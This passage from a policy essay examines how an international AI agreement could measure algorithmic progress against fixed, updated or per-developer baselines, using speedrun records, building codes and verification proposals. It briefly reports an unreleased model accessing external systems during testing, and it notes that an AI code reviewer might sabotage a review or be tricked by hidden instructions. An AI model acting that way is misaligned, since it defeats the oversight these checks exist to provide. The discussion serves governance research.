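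The figures would be worse if each laboratory only had to measure its own addition. Three laboratories could each legally add 1.4× to the same baseline in the same year, and the combined recipe at the next update would have a gain of up to 2.7×. A developer with a single 1.9× discovery might also be able to split it into two parts worth 1.38× each and publish the second after the regulator had added the first to the baseline.

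The regulator could compensate for each update by lowering the compute limits in proportion. After the five projects in the example, the ban would start at 4×10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about 6. This soon becomes impractical because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly for that reason, and they mention 8 as a possible later limit. A total gain of 2× would already lower the limit to 8.

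### Leaderboards that move with each record

Open training competitions continually update their reference points. The main speedrun track fixes the data, the hardware and the target, a validation loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb. Contributors can change nearly everything else, but a new record has to beat the latest one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests AI agents on 19 tasks drawn from this history, each starting from the previous record's code.

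| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Gain over previous record | Gain over first recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | GPT-2 replication | 45 | – | – |
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26× | 1.81× |
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the network | 15.2 | 1.47× | 2.96× |
| 12 | November 2024 | Faster software for long texts | 5.03 | 1.43× | 8.9× |
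| 41 | October 2025 | A variant of Muon | 2.345 | 1.006× | 19× |

None of the first 41 records was 1.5 times as fast as the one before it, so a regulator who updated the baseline after every record would have had no reason to stop any of them. Keeping the first recipe as the baseline would have meant stopping the competition at the third record. The records are measured in minutes rather than FLOP, but Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that speedups from sources other than fewer operations contributed only about 1.1× over the whole competition.

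This history complicates the case for re-baselining, because even a recent baseline didn't separate discoveries from known methods. METR classes Muon as a breakthrough, and developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Yet the record that introduced it gained only 1.26×. The largest gain, 1.47×, came from a bundle of changes that included two techniques METR lists among those early contributors borrowed to catch up with existing research.

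A record reflects only the methods that someone has tried. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, AI agents without internet access worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry 2,600, a gain of 1.27×. The best agents made much more progress than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones in existing papers. To make the baseline represent what is known, a regulator would have to look for good published methods and add them, rather than wait for developers to use them.

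Bug fixes could also look like algorithmic progress. One speedrun record came partly from an AI system called Station, which noticed that the compiled code was ignoring one of the settings. According to METR, human contributors had missed the error for months.

Updating the baseline also means measuring it again whenever the test conditions change. After record 21, the organizers started timing ten previously untimed steps and banned a slow compiler setting. The same recipe's time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, and later to 3.014 with a newer version of PyTorch. The next three records took 2.990, 2.979 and 2.966 minutes. All three were slower than record 21's original time and counted as records only because the organizers had re-timed it.

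During the second re-timing, Jordan also changed some constants for 8-bit arithmetic, expecting a slight improvement, but this probably made the model slightly worse. Entrants normally have to provide enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. The organizers had waived this requirement for changes that affected only the software's speed. Later tests found that records 23 and 24, and very likely 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281, just over the target. Jordan and colleagues let all four stand because the fault probably lay with the reference. A regulator would need to test every update to the baseline, even one that wasn't supposed to affect learning.

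Errors in measuring the gain from each update can compound. A regulator with a moving baseline has to multiply the gains from all the updates to find the total gain since the agreement began. If each measurement has an independent error of about 5%, the error in the total after ten updates is about 16%. If every measurement is 5% too high, the total is 63% too high. Keeping the first recipe and occasionally rerunning it would catch this drift.

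The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy keeps a similar leaderboard for nanochat, his open project for training a small chatbot. It records the time needed to match GPT-2's largest version on a set of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes a script that always contains the current best recipe. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) says he adapted most of the improvements from the speedrun, though some of its methods didn't work in nanochat.

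The first run, on January 29, 2026, took 3.04 hours. By March 9, the time was down to 1.80 hours. The four steps had gains of 1.04×, 1.06×, 1.36× and 1.12×, so none of them would have crossed a 1.5× limit against the run before it. But the March 3 entry already had a gain of 1.51× against the first run, so a baseline frozen at the end of January would have been out of date in less than five weeks. The largest step came from a new data set, and part of the gain came from 8-bit arithmetic, which isn't counted in FLOP.

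### A fixed reference with a moving limit

Building codes have dealt with the same choice differently. The engineering society ASHRAE publishes Standard 90.1, an energy standard that many American building codes use. Under its Appendix G, a designer simulates a year of energy use for the proposed building and for a reference version of it. The performance cost index is the proposed building's energy cost divided by the reference version's, so a more efficient building has a lower index.

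The reference building used to become stricter with each edition of the standard. Rosenberg and Eley (2013) described this as inconvenient because the modeling rules changed every few years and a designer could need different models to satisfy the building code, earn a green rating and qualify for tax incentives. They presented an amendment that would use one unchanging reference for all these purposes.

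The 2016 edition adopted this approach. Its reference building roughly matches the requirements of the 2004 standard, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy. The laboratory's *ASHRAE 90.1 Appendix G* explains that each new edition keeps the same reference but requires the proposed building to beat it by a larger margin. The target also depends on the type of building and the climate. Green rating programs such as LEED can use the same method, according to the US Department of Energy (2024), so one index can show both whether a building complies and how far it exceeds the code.

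An AI regulator could likewise freeze the recipe and raise the limit as public methods improve. If public methods had reached 1.44× over the frozen recipe, the limit for a complete recipe would rise from 1.5× to 1.5 × 1.44 = 2.16×. A laboratory whose recipe had a gain of 2.4× over the frozen recipe would exceed the limit. Updating the baseline instead would give the same result, because the laboratory's gain would be 2.4 / 1.44 = 1.67×, which is above the original 1.5× limit. But the ASHRAE method keeps all gains on one scale, because they are always measured against the same recipe.

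This arrangement seems better than replacing the recipe at every update, though buildings are an easier case. A building designer wants to show a large saving, while an AI developer under a research limit would want to show a small one. Simulating a 2004-style building also takes no more work in 2026 than it did in 2016, whereas an old training recipe needs more and more compute to match new ones. The regulator would therefore have to replace the old recipe eventually.

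ASHRAE decides how much better than the reference a new building should be, while the AI limit would have to follow what the public already knew. An error in measuring that public knowledge would change what was legal. The limit might also need different values for different sizes of training run, because a method's gain can depend on scale, much as the building targets vary with climate.

### Updates during a halt that works

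The speedrun and nanochat are efforts to make progress as fast as possible. If a halt succeeded, the best public recipe would hardly change, so the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline would matter much less.

Scher's speculative guess that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level gives a rough idea of how fast public methods would improve. If progress slowed in proportion, the draft agreement's 3× a year would become 3^0.1, or 1.12× a year, at 10% of the earlier effort. Public methods would then take 3.7 years to get 1.5× ahead of a frozen recipe. At 1%, they would take 37 years. If the earlier rate were Ho's best guess of 10× a year, they would take 1.8 years at 10% of the earlier effort. Progress might not slow in proportion, particularly if AI systems do most of the remaining research. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps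 all, by the time an agreement takes effect.

Most updates would then respond to information that escaped the restrictions or arose outside them. Some of this information would come from permitted research. The draft agreement allows and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and someone who found a better optimizer for a medical model might find that it also worked for language models. Other information would come from countries outside the agreement. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some states would not sign and would have much less, but still meaningful, ability to develop frontier AI.

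Leaks are harder to deal with. When an agreement took effect, AI companies would hold private methods well ahead of the public ones. If one leaked, adding it to the baseline would excuse everyone who used it, including whoever leaked it, but leaving it out would mean still counting a publicly available method toward each laboratory's gain.

A leaked method that makes training 1.2 times as efficient could go into the baseline with a small cut to the compute thresholds. But a recipe 10 times as efficient as the public ones, like Magic's, would require cutting the number of H100s allowed without monitoring from 16 to fewer than 2. With a leak that large, it would probably be better to keep the old baseline and ban the leaked method.

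An official recipe can also spread dangerous information. The draft requires each government to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. The division would therefore know about improvements that were not public. If it added them to a published baseline, it would reveal them to everyone, even though the draft forbids governments to teach or publish banned research. So the official recipe should include only methods that are already widely available, even when the division knows about better ones.

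Developers could exploit this rule by publishing a method to get it into the baseline, then building on it. Five rounds of 1.4× gains would compound to 5.4×. Under the draft, publishing a banned method is a violation, but publishing a method below the limit would be legal. A ceiling on the total gain, measured against the original recipe, would stop this sequence.

### When to update and what to include

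A regulator could update the baseline on fixed dates or whenever the best public recipe has improved by a set amount. Fixed dates are easier to plan around. Finke makes a similar point about agreements that expire after a set period, noting that the expiry date is easy to verify and that earlier treaties offer good precedents. But developers who expect a restriction to end can use the remaining time to prepare.

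The same could happen with a scheduled update. Suppose a laboratory has a recipe with a gain of 1.6×, and a public method that gives a 1.2× gain is due to enter the baseline in January. The laboratory's recipe includes that method, so its gain will fall to 1.33× after the update, and the laboratory could report the lower figure by hiding its result for a few months.

With an event trigger, the regulator would update the recipe when public methods outperformed it by, for example, 1.2×. The effective limit on a laboratory's own contribution would then be between 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25× and 1.5×, depending on how long ago the last update was. During a successful halt, years might pass without an update. An event trigger therefore suits a halt better than a yearly schedule, which would create work and lobbying even when nothing had changed.

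To apply the trigger, the regulator has to know what is publicly known. Scher points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which systematically collects scientific publications to help it detect undeclared nuclear work, and suggests doing the same for AI research. According to the draft agreement's commentary, the monitored training runs are also expected to keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date" on progress despite the ban.

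Before adding a method, the regulator would need to confirm that it works. nanochat's fourth record shows how fragile this evidence can be. Karpathy ran the recipe seven times and got an average test score of 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565. Three runs scored below GPT-2. Without the best run, the average would have been 0.2554, and the recipe would have failed to beat GPT-2. Karpathy also noted that shuffling the data differently could give better results.

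Testing very small gains would take an impractical number of runs. MLCommons recorded 3% variation between runs for its Llama model. With that much variation, a regulator using the speedrun's 1% significance level would need roughly 270 runs of each recipe to have an even chance of confirming a gain as small as record 41's 0.6%. A gain of 20% would usually show up in a single pair of runs. This is a good reason to wait until several small improvements together reach 1.2× and then test them as one recipe.

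A useful update should also work at more than one model size. In nanochat's third record, Karpathy doubled the batch size because he had tuned the old value on a much smaller model. He then replaced the fixed value with a formula that calculates batch size from model depth. A proposed change to nanochat has to work across the whole range of model sizes and be worth any complexity it adds to the code. Both conditions would suit an official baseline, which inspectors in many countries have to run. A recent publication date shouldn't be enough to justify an update, since newer recipes sometimes score worse than older ones.

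### Who decides

Under the draft agreement, the Research Controls division would probably be responsible for updating an official baseline. The division can revise the definition of restricted research when conditions change, or when a researcher, organization or government asks it to.

Each member of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can veto any change. If either vetoed an update, the old recipe would stay in force. A government that wanted less research could therefore freeze the baseline by vetoing every update, while one that wanted more would need the other's consent.

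The text has a small gap. Article III lists the articles for which the technical body can propose ordinary technical changes, but omits Article VIII, on restricted research, even though Article VIII refers back to the Article III process. The process seems clearly meant to apply to Article VIII, but an agreement with an official baseline should state explicitly that the process covers the baseline.

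In an emergency, the head of the technical body can make a change without waiting for the Council, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This power would be useful for banning a leaked method quickly, but it would be hard to justify using it for a routine baseline update. As public methods improve, an old baseline makes the rule too strict, which is unfair to researchers but doesn't threaten security.

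Thirty days should be enough for the technical work, since a small cluster can tune a recipe in about two days. Two rival governments could easily need more than thirty days to agree. A panel of independent experts might be quicker, but Finke warns that governments could disagree with it about the risks and see its authority as restricting their sovereignty. The experts could instead publish the measured gains and let the governments set the limit.

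### Notice and research already under way

The draft sets no notice period for changes to research rules. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement, based on the shortest time in which a developer has built a frontier data center. The notice period for a baseline update needs a separate justification. Researchers don't need time to adjust to an update that only relaxes the rule, but if an update tightens it, they need enough time to finish or stop safely, except in an emergency.

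A stronger baseline almost always relaxes the rule, because a complete recipe's gain falls when the baseline it is compared with improves. Research that was legal before the update remains legal. The difficult cases are projects over the old limit but under the new one. If the update made them legal retroactively, laboratories would have a reason to break the rule and wait for the next update. Inspectors should therefore use the baseline in force when the laboratory did the work.

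Tightening could happen when the regulator corrects a mistake. If an official recipe contained a method that didn't really work, removing it could weaken the baseline and raise a project's measured gain from 1.45× to 1.55×. The laboratory would have relied on the regulator's own figures, so it would be reasonable to make the laboratory stop without penalizing it for what it had already done.

These distinctions require a reliable record of when each project started and what it planned to do. Scher lists 28 verification methods, one of which is to have researchers register plans for monitored research in advance. The registration could also name the baseline version.

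Keeping up with a changing baseline can be difficult even when that is the goal. In May 2026, Prime Intellect had AI agents compete in an optimizer speedrun. Their instructions were to improve on each new record, but they kept trying to beat the original 3,500 steps until a person intervened. Human competitors later overtook the agents' results, and the company extended the experiment overnight to try to catch up.

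## Measuring against each developer's own recipe

A regulator could compare each new method with the recipe its developer already uses, instead of comparing every developer's methods with a single public recipe, whether frozen or updated. The developer would train models with and without the new method, keeping the rest of its recipe the same, and the legal limit would apply to the difference.

A compute cap fails when someone trains a dangerous model with a permitted amount of compute, and the developers with the best methods are the closest to doing that. The regulator therefore most needs to know whether a new method would bring them closer still. The case for measuring against each developer's own recipe is that a public recipe may lack methods these developers already use, and so can give a misleading answer.

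Suppose the public recipe needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a given loss, and a new technique cuts this to 6.25×10^19, a gain of 1.6×. A leading laboratory already has a private technique with much the same effect, along with other improvements, and reaches the same loss with 5×10^19 FLOP. Adding the new technique cuts the laboratory's compute only to 4.76×10^19 FLOP, a gain of 1.05×. The table applies the illustrative limit of 1.5× to these invented numbers.

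| Comparison | FLOP before | FLOP after | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public recipe, without and with the technique | 10^20 | 6.25×10^19 | 1.6× | Restricted |
| Public recipe against the laboratory's complete new recipe | 10^20 | 4.76×10^19 | 2.1× | Restricted |
| Laboratory's own recipe, without and with the technique | 5×10^19 | 4.76×10^19 | 1.05× | Allowed |

The first two tests would stop work that saves the laboratory less than 5% of its compute. The second test would stop nearly everything the laboratory tried. Magic would face the same problem under a frozen public recipe.

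The opposite error is more dangerous. Some techniques work only in combination with others, so a technique might give a 1.1× gain on the public recipe but 1.7× on the most capable developer's own recipe. A regulator who tested it on the public recipe would allow it, and that developer would advance by more than the limit.

The rule would have to define a developer's "own" recipe. Developers run many versions at once, so one option is to use the recipe behind the latest flagship model. The rule would also have to fix the date from which the recipe is taken. If the baseline were updated whenever the developer adopted a new method, small gains could compound without limit, as they could under frequent updates to a public recipe. Freezing each developer's recipe on the day the agreement took effect would prevent this. A new company would have no recipe to freeze and would presumably start from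 the public one.

### What developers disclose about their recipes

Outsiders couldn't run such a test today because leading developers keep their recipes secret. This secrecy is fairly recent. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, but that much of the best information about what drives AI progress now stays inside the companies.

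*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, since only nine indicators stayed the same, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Only 7 of the 23 companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 a year earlier.

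The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies satisfied for their flagship models of mid-2025.

| Model | Architecture and other model information | Properties of the training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| xAI Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta Llama 4 | 75% | 20% | 22% |
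| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google and xAI each earned only one point on compute, for naming their compute provider. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. IBM was also the only company to release code that lets others train its model.

The index has no separate indicator for the optimizer. Training code would show it, and developers of open-weight models sometimes name it in their technical reports, as Arcee did with Muon in 2026. But another team would also need the optimizer's settings, which can take a lot of work to find. IBM estimates that it spent $2 million on hyperparameter searches for its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run.

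Companies have not become more open about compute since then. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) presents a timeline of leading models, and no company has reported the training compute of any model on it. Epoch AI estimates the figure for some models, with errors of up to a factor of 30, but almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough estimate. Without more precise compute figures, nobody outside a company can tell whether its methods have improved by 1.5×.

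Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### How far public recipes trail private ones

No one appears to have published a direct measurement of the gap between the best private recipe and the best public one. The closest evidence compares finished models. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of about four months. Scher guesses that the methods known to the open-source community are "perhaps several months behind the frontier".

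If better methods accounted for the whole 4.4-month lag, it would equal a gain of about 1.5× at the draft agreement's rate of 3× a year (3^(4.4/12)). The gain would be 2.3× at Ho's best guess of 10× a year and 1.3× at the low estimate of 2.1× a year from Gundlach and colleagues.

These figures could overstate or understate the gap in methods. They overstate it if closed models are ahead partly because their developers use more compute. They may understate it because training an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs can improve the model more than it improves the recipe. A recipe that anyone can repeat may also be further behind than the best open-weight models, whose developers keep parts of their recipes private. Magic's tenfold advantage over leading open-weight base models suggests that individual developers can be much further ahead than the average lag implies.

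The gap is probably around 1.5× or larger, which is enough to change the conclusions about many methods. A regulator with access to the private recipes could measure it directly.

### "Effective compute" in company safety frameworks

The nearest existing practice is the use of effective compute in the companies' own safety policies. Effective compute multiplies the amount of computing in a training run by the efficiency of the methods. If a new model uses twice as many FLOP as its predecessor and its methods are twice as efficient, it has 4 times the effective compute.

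Anthropic made this measure part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they need. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes the October 2024 version. Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment to check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown by more than 4×, since its last comprehensive assessment. If so, it carried out another comprehensive assessment. The post objects that Anthropic only promised to run the preliminary check "routinely", and argues for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

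This rule resembles an own-recipe baseline because it compares a company's new model with its earlier one. The resemblance would be closer under a compute cap, because if two successive models both used the maximum permitted compute, any growth in effective compute would have to come from better methods. A 4× rise in effective compute would then mean a compute-equivalent gain of 4×.

Two features of the rule would suit a research limit. First, the reference stays the same until the next comprehensive assessment, so small improvements accumulate. Three successive gains of 1.6× would multiply to 4.1× and trigger new tests. Second, the six-month deadline applies even if the company underestimates its progress. An error would matter less than under a treaty, though, because the rule only decides when testing starts, while a legal limit would decide whether a laboratory could do the work at all.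 If Anthropic measured 3.9× when the true figure was 4.1×, its tests would start late.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seems to have moved away from this trigger. The table of contents used to include sections on preliminary and comprehensive assessments, but version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has neither. The policy now centers on a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, with rules for their timing and external review.

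OpenAI's policies have also changed. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for evaluations to track the level of catastrophic risk. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on specific capability areas that could cause severe harm, such as biology and chemistry. A companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". This leaves open whether OpenAI uses effective compute internally. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing another revision after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

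Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in less than three years. A treaty could borrow the idea of effective compute from such policies, but it would need its own definition that no company could change.

### How a regulator could inspect a secret recipe

The draft agreement already gives inspectors access to private recipes for larger training runs. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the government responsible must report all the training code and data to the technical body. The body's staff can examine them under supervision, either on site or through an approved secure system that logs access. Inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. If the staff don't get enough access, they can refuse permission for the run. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing.

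A baseline comparison at 10^20 FLOP uses a hundredth of the compute at which these powers begin. For experiments below that threshold, the regulator would have to rely on other parts of the draft. Governments must make controlled research, which the agreement monitors but doesn't ban, available for review. The United States and China may also provide auditors who work inside selected organizations, including former AI research laboratories.

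Human auditors could learn a lot of secrets this way, so Scher suggests having an AI system screen a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what matters for compliance. Inspectors might learn that a program contains a new training algorithm without seeing how the algorithm works. But the inspectors would need to know that the right review takes place every time, and they would need an AI reviewer that is competent, doesn't sabotage the review, and can't be tricked by instructions hidden in the code.

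Reading the code can show whether a method is new, but measuring its gain requires training models. No one appears to have proposed a complete procedure for doing this with secret recipes. One could combine several existing ideas:

1. On the day the agreement takes effect, each developer gives the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its recipe. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the recipe, and it doesn't reveal the contents. Scher mentions a similar signed record of software for later audits.
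2. To test a new method, the developer loads the old and new recipes onto a small cluster that both governments have secured. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend building trusted clusters of this kind for confidential checks.
3. Software on the cluster confirms the old recipe's fingerprint, trains models with both recipes and calculates the gain.
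4. The cluster reports only whether the gain exceeds the limit, then erases the recipes.

The comparison would be fairly easy to verify, since inspectors could repeat both short runs. It would be harder to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the recipe the developer really uses. Inspectors could rerun part of the flagship model's training and compare the result with saved copies of the model, but Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such partial reruns is an unsolved problem.

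Much of the necessary technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on models, data and code, but that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it doesn't show that the same tools would detect a small secret experiment. Fist and colleagues think no AI verification technology is mature, and they cite an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people work on it worldwide.

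Even if all this worked, only people with access to the trusted cluster could repeat a disputed test, and everyone else would have to trust the result. Defenders could reply that arms control has never depended on public checks. Under the START I nuclear treaty, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia gave each other nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret it. The two governments that most need assurance about AI research could likewise check each other's tests without publishing the results.

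This reply creates a problem for the laboratories, because the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering. An American laboratory that gave its recipe to the technical body would in effect be giving it to China, and a Chinese laboratory would in effect be giving its recipe to the United States. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that sensitive information could leak under the agreement. The fingerprint procedure would reduce this risk because the technical body would never hold the recipe. But both governments would have to trust the cluster's hardware and software, including parts made by the other side.

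### The same technique, legal for one company and illegal for another

If a second company that uses the public recipe wanted to adopt the technique from the earlier example, its gain would be 1.6×, so the work would be illegal, although the leading laboratory could use the same technique legally. The rule would protect the leader's advantage by letting it keep making small improvements while preventing a less capable developer from catching up in a single step.

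One defense of this result is that catching up is dangerous too. When a second company has frontier methods, inspectors must monitor another organization, and the methods could leak from one more place. If the agreement is meant to limit how many developers have these methods, the unequal treatment serves that purpose.

But this defense doesn't fit well with the original argument for own-recipe baselines, which was that the regulator should watch whether the most capable developers advance. Even with the technique, the second company would need 6.25×10^19 FLOP to reach the target loss, more than the 5×10^19 the leader needs now, so the frontier wouldn't move. Taken literally, the original argument supports comparing every developer with the most efficient recipe anyone has.

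Using the leader's recipe as the baseline would be more consistent but much looser for everyone except the leader. The second company could improve on the public recipe by almost 3× before exceeding the leader's recipe by 1.5×. The regulator would have to set the compute thresholds assuming that any developer might reach the frontier.

It would also leak information. If the regulator told the second company that a 1.6× technique was legal because it didn't advance the frontier, the company would learn that a competitor had something at least as good. By submitting several proposals, it could work out roughly how far ahead the leader was.

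Own-recipe baselines leak less information because each verdict depends only on the applicant's recipe. But if the regulator published the verdicts, the second company could see that the leader was allowed to use a technique the second company was forbidden to use, and infer that the leader already had an equivalent. Keeping the verdicts secret would prevent this inference but make it difficult for a company to challenge unequal treatment.

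A compromise would be to use private baselines only for the few developers whose recipes are clearly ahead of the public one, and the public recipe for everyone else. Most researchers would then have a rule they could check themselves, and only the developers most likely to advance the frontier would need the expensive confidential tests. The second company would still face a stricter rule on this technique than the leader, but the same rule as every other company that uses public methods.

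### The risk of publishing a strong baseline

A regulator could make the test fairer and easier to check by publishing the best private recipe as the official baseline, but this would give everyone the methods the agreement is trying to contain. Adding secret discoveries to an updated baseline would do the same. Regulators could lower the compute thresholds in response, but they couldn't make the recipe secret again.

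The draft's precedents favor secrecy. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, even when a private researcher produces it.

Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced government. A central archive of every leading recipe would be an especially valuable target. If each developer kept its own recipe and the technical body held only a fingerprint of it, the recipes would at least not all be in one place.

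The regulator could also publish how well the best private recipe performs without revealing how it works. A table could give the recipe's loss at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and other developers could compare their own results. Fist and colleagues offer some support for this. They argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand industry-level technical metrics well, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the countries. They are more cautious about publishing specific breakthroughs.

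Publishing performance figures carries some risk because competitors would learn from a sudden improvement that a breakthrough was possible and have more reason to look for it. Reporting broad ranges after a delay would reduce this risk but make the figures less useful for measuring gains close to 1.5×. Even exact figures would only allow comparisons between complete recipes, so someone would still have to run the best private recipe to find out what a single technique adds to it.

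## Listing approved techniques instead of measuring gains

With any baseline recipe, someone has to train models and compare the results to measure gains. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement avoids this for training runs above 10^22 FLOP by restricting them to the methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved training methods kept by the international technical body.

Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. They can require changes or refuse the run, and the draft doesn't limit refusals to runs that use unlisted techniques. The technical body also approves in advance a set of small modifications that the developer may make during training but must report. Marin changed its method partway through its 32B run because training had become unstable. Under this rule, it could have done so only if the technical body had already approved the fix.

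The list fixes which methods are permitted, so no one has to measure how much each one contributes. A developer can combine any listed architecture with any listed optimizer. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect, and that inspectors would flag any later algorithm as a violation of the research restrictions. The draft agreement is more flexible, because it lets the technical body change the list and doesn't limit the list to old methods.

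### Why a list is easier to enforce

A reviewer with a list of approved techniques only has to check whether a method is on it. They don't need to know how well the developer tuned the method, what data the developer used, or whether the gain would persist in a larger run. They can also do this before training starts, when no dangerous model exists yet.

A list of approved techniques works for gains too small to measure. Confirming the 0.6% improvement in the speedrun's record 41 would take hundreds of runs, but a reviewer could see from the code that the optimizer had changed. The list also works for very large gains. If the transformer had appeared during a halt, inspectors would have kept it out of monitored runs before anyone knew it saved a factor of 7. And small improvements couldn't compound, as they can when a regulator keeps updating the baseline, because new ones wouldn't be on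 the list.

The list also treats developers more equally. A technique would have the same legal status for a leading laboratory as for its rival. A university that combined five published methods into a recipe with a 1.6× gain would comply with the law if all five were on the list.

### Reviewing training code for novel methods

Scher describes a similar check, in which developers would have to submit all their code before training on monitored clusters, which under the agreement include nearly all large ones. If a group secretly developed a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, it would need far more chips to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors or an automated reviewer could then find the algorithm when the group tried to use it on a monitored cluster. Scher considers this one of the most valuable of his 28 mechanisms, although it can't stop a group that also does its large-scale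 training in secret.

In Scher's version, an algorithm passes if it was previously known or if it is irrelevant to frontier AI. This is more lenient than the list, which excludes every new method until the technical body approves it. But judging relevance requires predicting what a method might do for frontier models, and Scher sees the same difficulty in reviewing research plans.

Scher and colleagues say that a novel method in a monitored run would be evidence of restricted research. The evidence could be weak, since permitted research on specific applications can also produce new training methods. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run just under 10^22 FLOP can train a model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. Someone could invent an optimizer for a model of that size and conflict with the list only when they used it to train a larger one.

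Officials would have to go back to Article VIII and its undefined phrase "dramatically reduce" to decide whether the invention itself was illegal. The list therefore removes the need for a baseline only when someone uses a method at scale. Barnett's study of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 found that much of the research happens well below that level.

### Deciding what counts as one method

A list also needs a rule for telling methods apart, which the draft doesn't provide. An entry for "Adam and its variants" would cover AdamH, the optimizer in Delphi, and any variant invented later. An entry for one exact version of the code would exclude those variants, but it would also exclude a corrected version. The technical body would probably have to define each method mathematically and state which changes leave it the same method.

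Private methods are also hard to list. A laboratory may have used a secret technique for years before the agreement. The date rule allows the technique, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the laboratory's old recipe could help prove when it was in use. But if the technical body added the technique to a public list, competitors would learn about it. If the body kept the entry confidential, only the laboratory that already had the technique could knowingly use it, and the list would no longer treat everyone equally.

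### Gains without a new method

The most serious weakness of a list is that developers can improve a recipe without adding a technique. For example, changing from the Kaplan scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule brought an estimated gain of 3.7×, but the training code could have stayed the same apart from a few numbers. Unless the list included scaling rules, which the draft doesn't mention, an inspector would have had no reason to object.

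Combining known methods can help just as much. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared design choices for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. The comparison took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They say it works by "integrating existing methods, rather than inventing novel methods". In their tests on mathematics problems, it outperformed the recipes behind several well-known models, including DeepSeek's.

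Khatri and colleagues fit each recipe's results with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the training compute and R₀ is the starting score. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As C grows, the score approaches A, the highest level the recipe can reach.

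In Khatri and colleagues' experiment, one small change, performing the last layer's calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which disrupts learning. The company MiniMax had already found that the change reduces this mismatch. According to the fitted curves, the old setup couldn't reach a score of 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the change's compute-equivalent gain at that score is infinite. The draft's definition of training methods doesn't mention numerical precision. Khatri and colleagues also found that the batch size, an ordinary setting, can change A.

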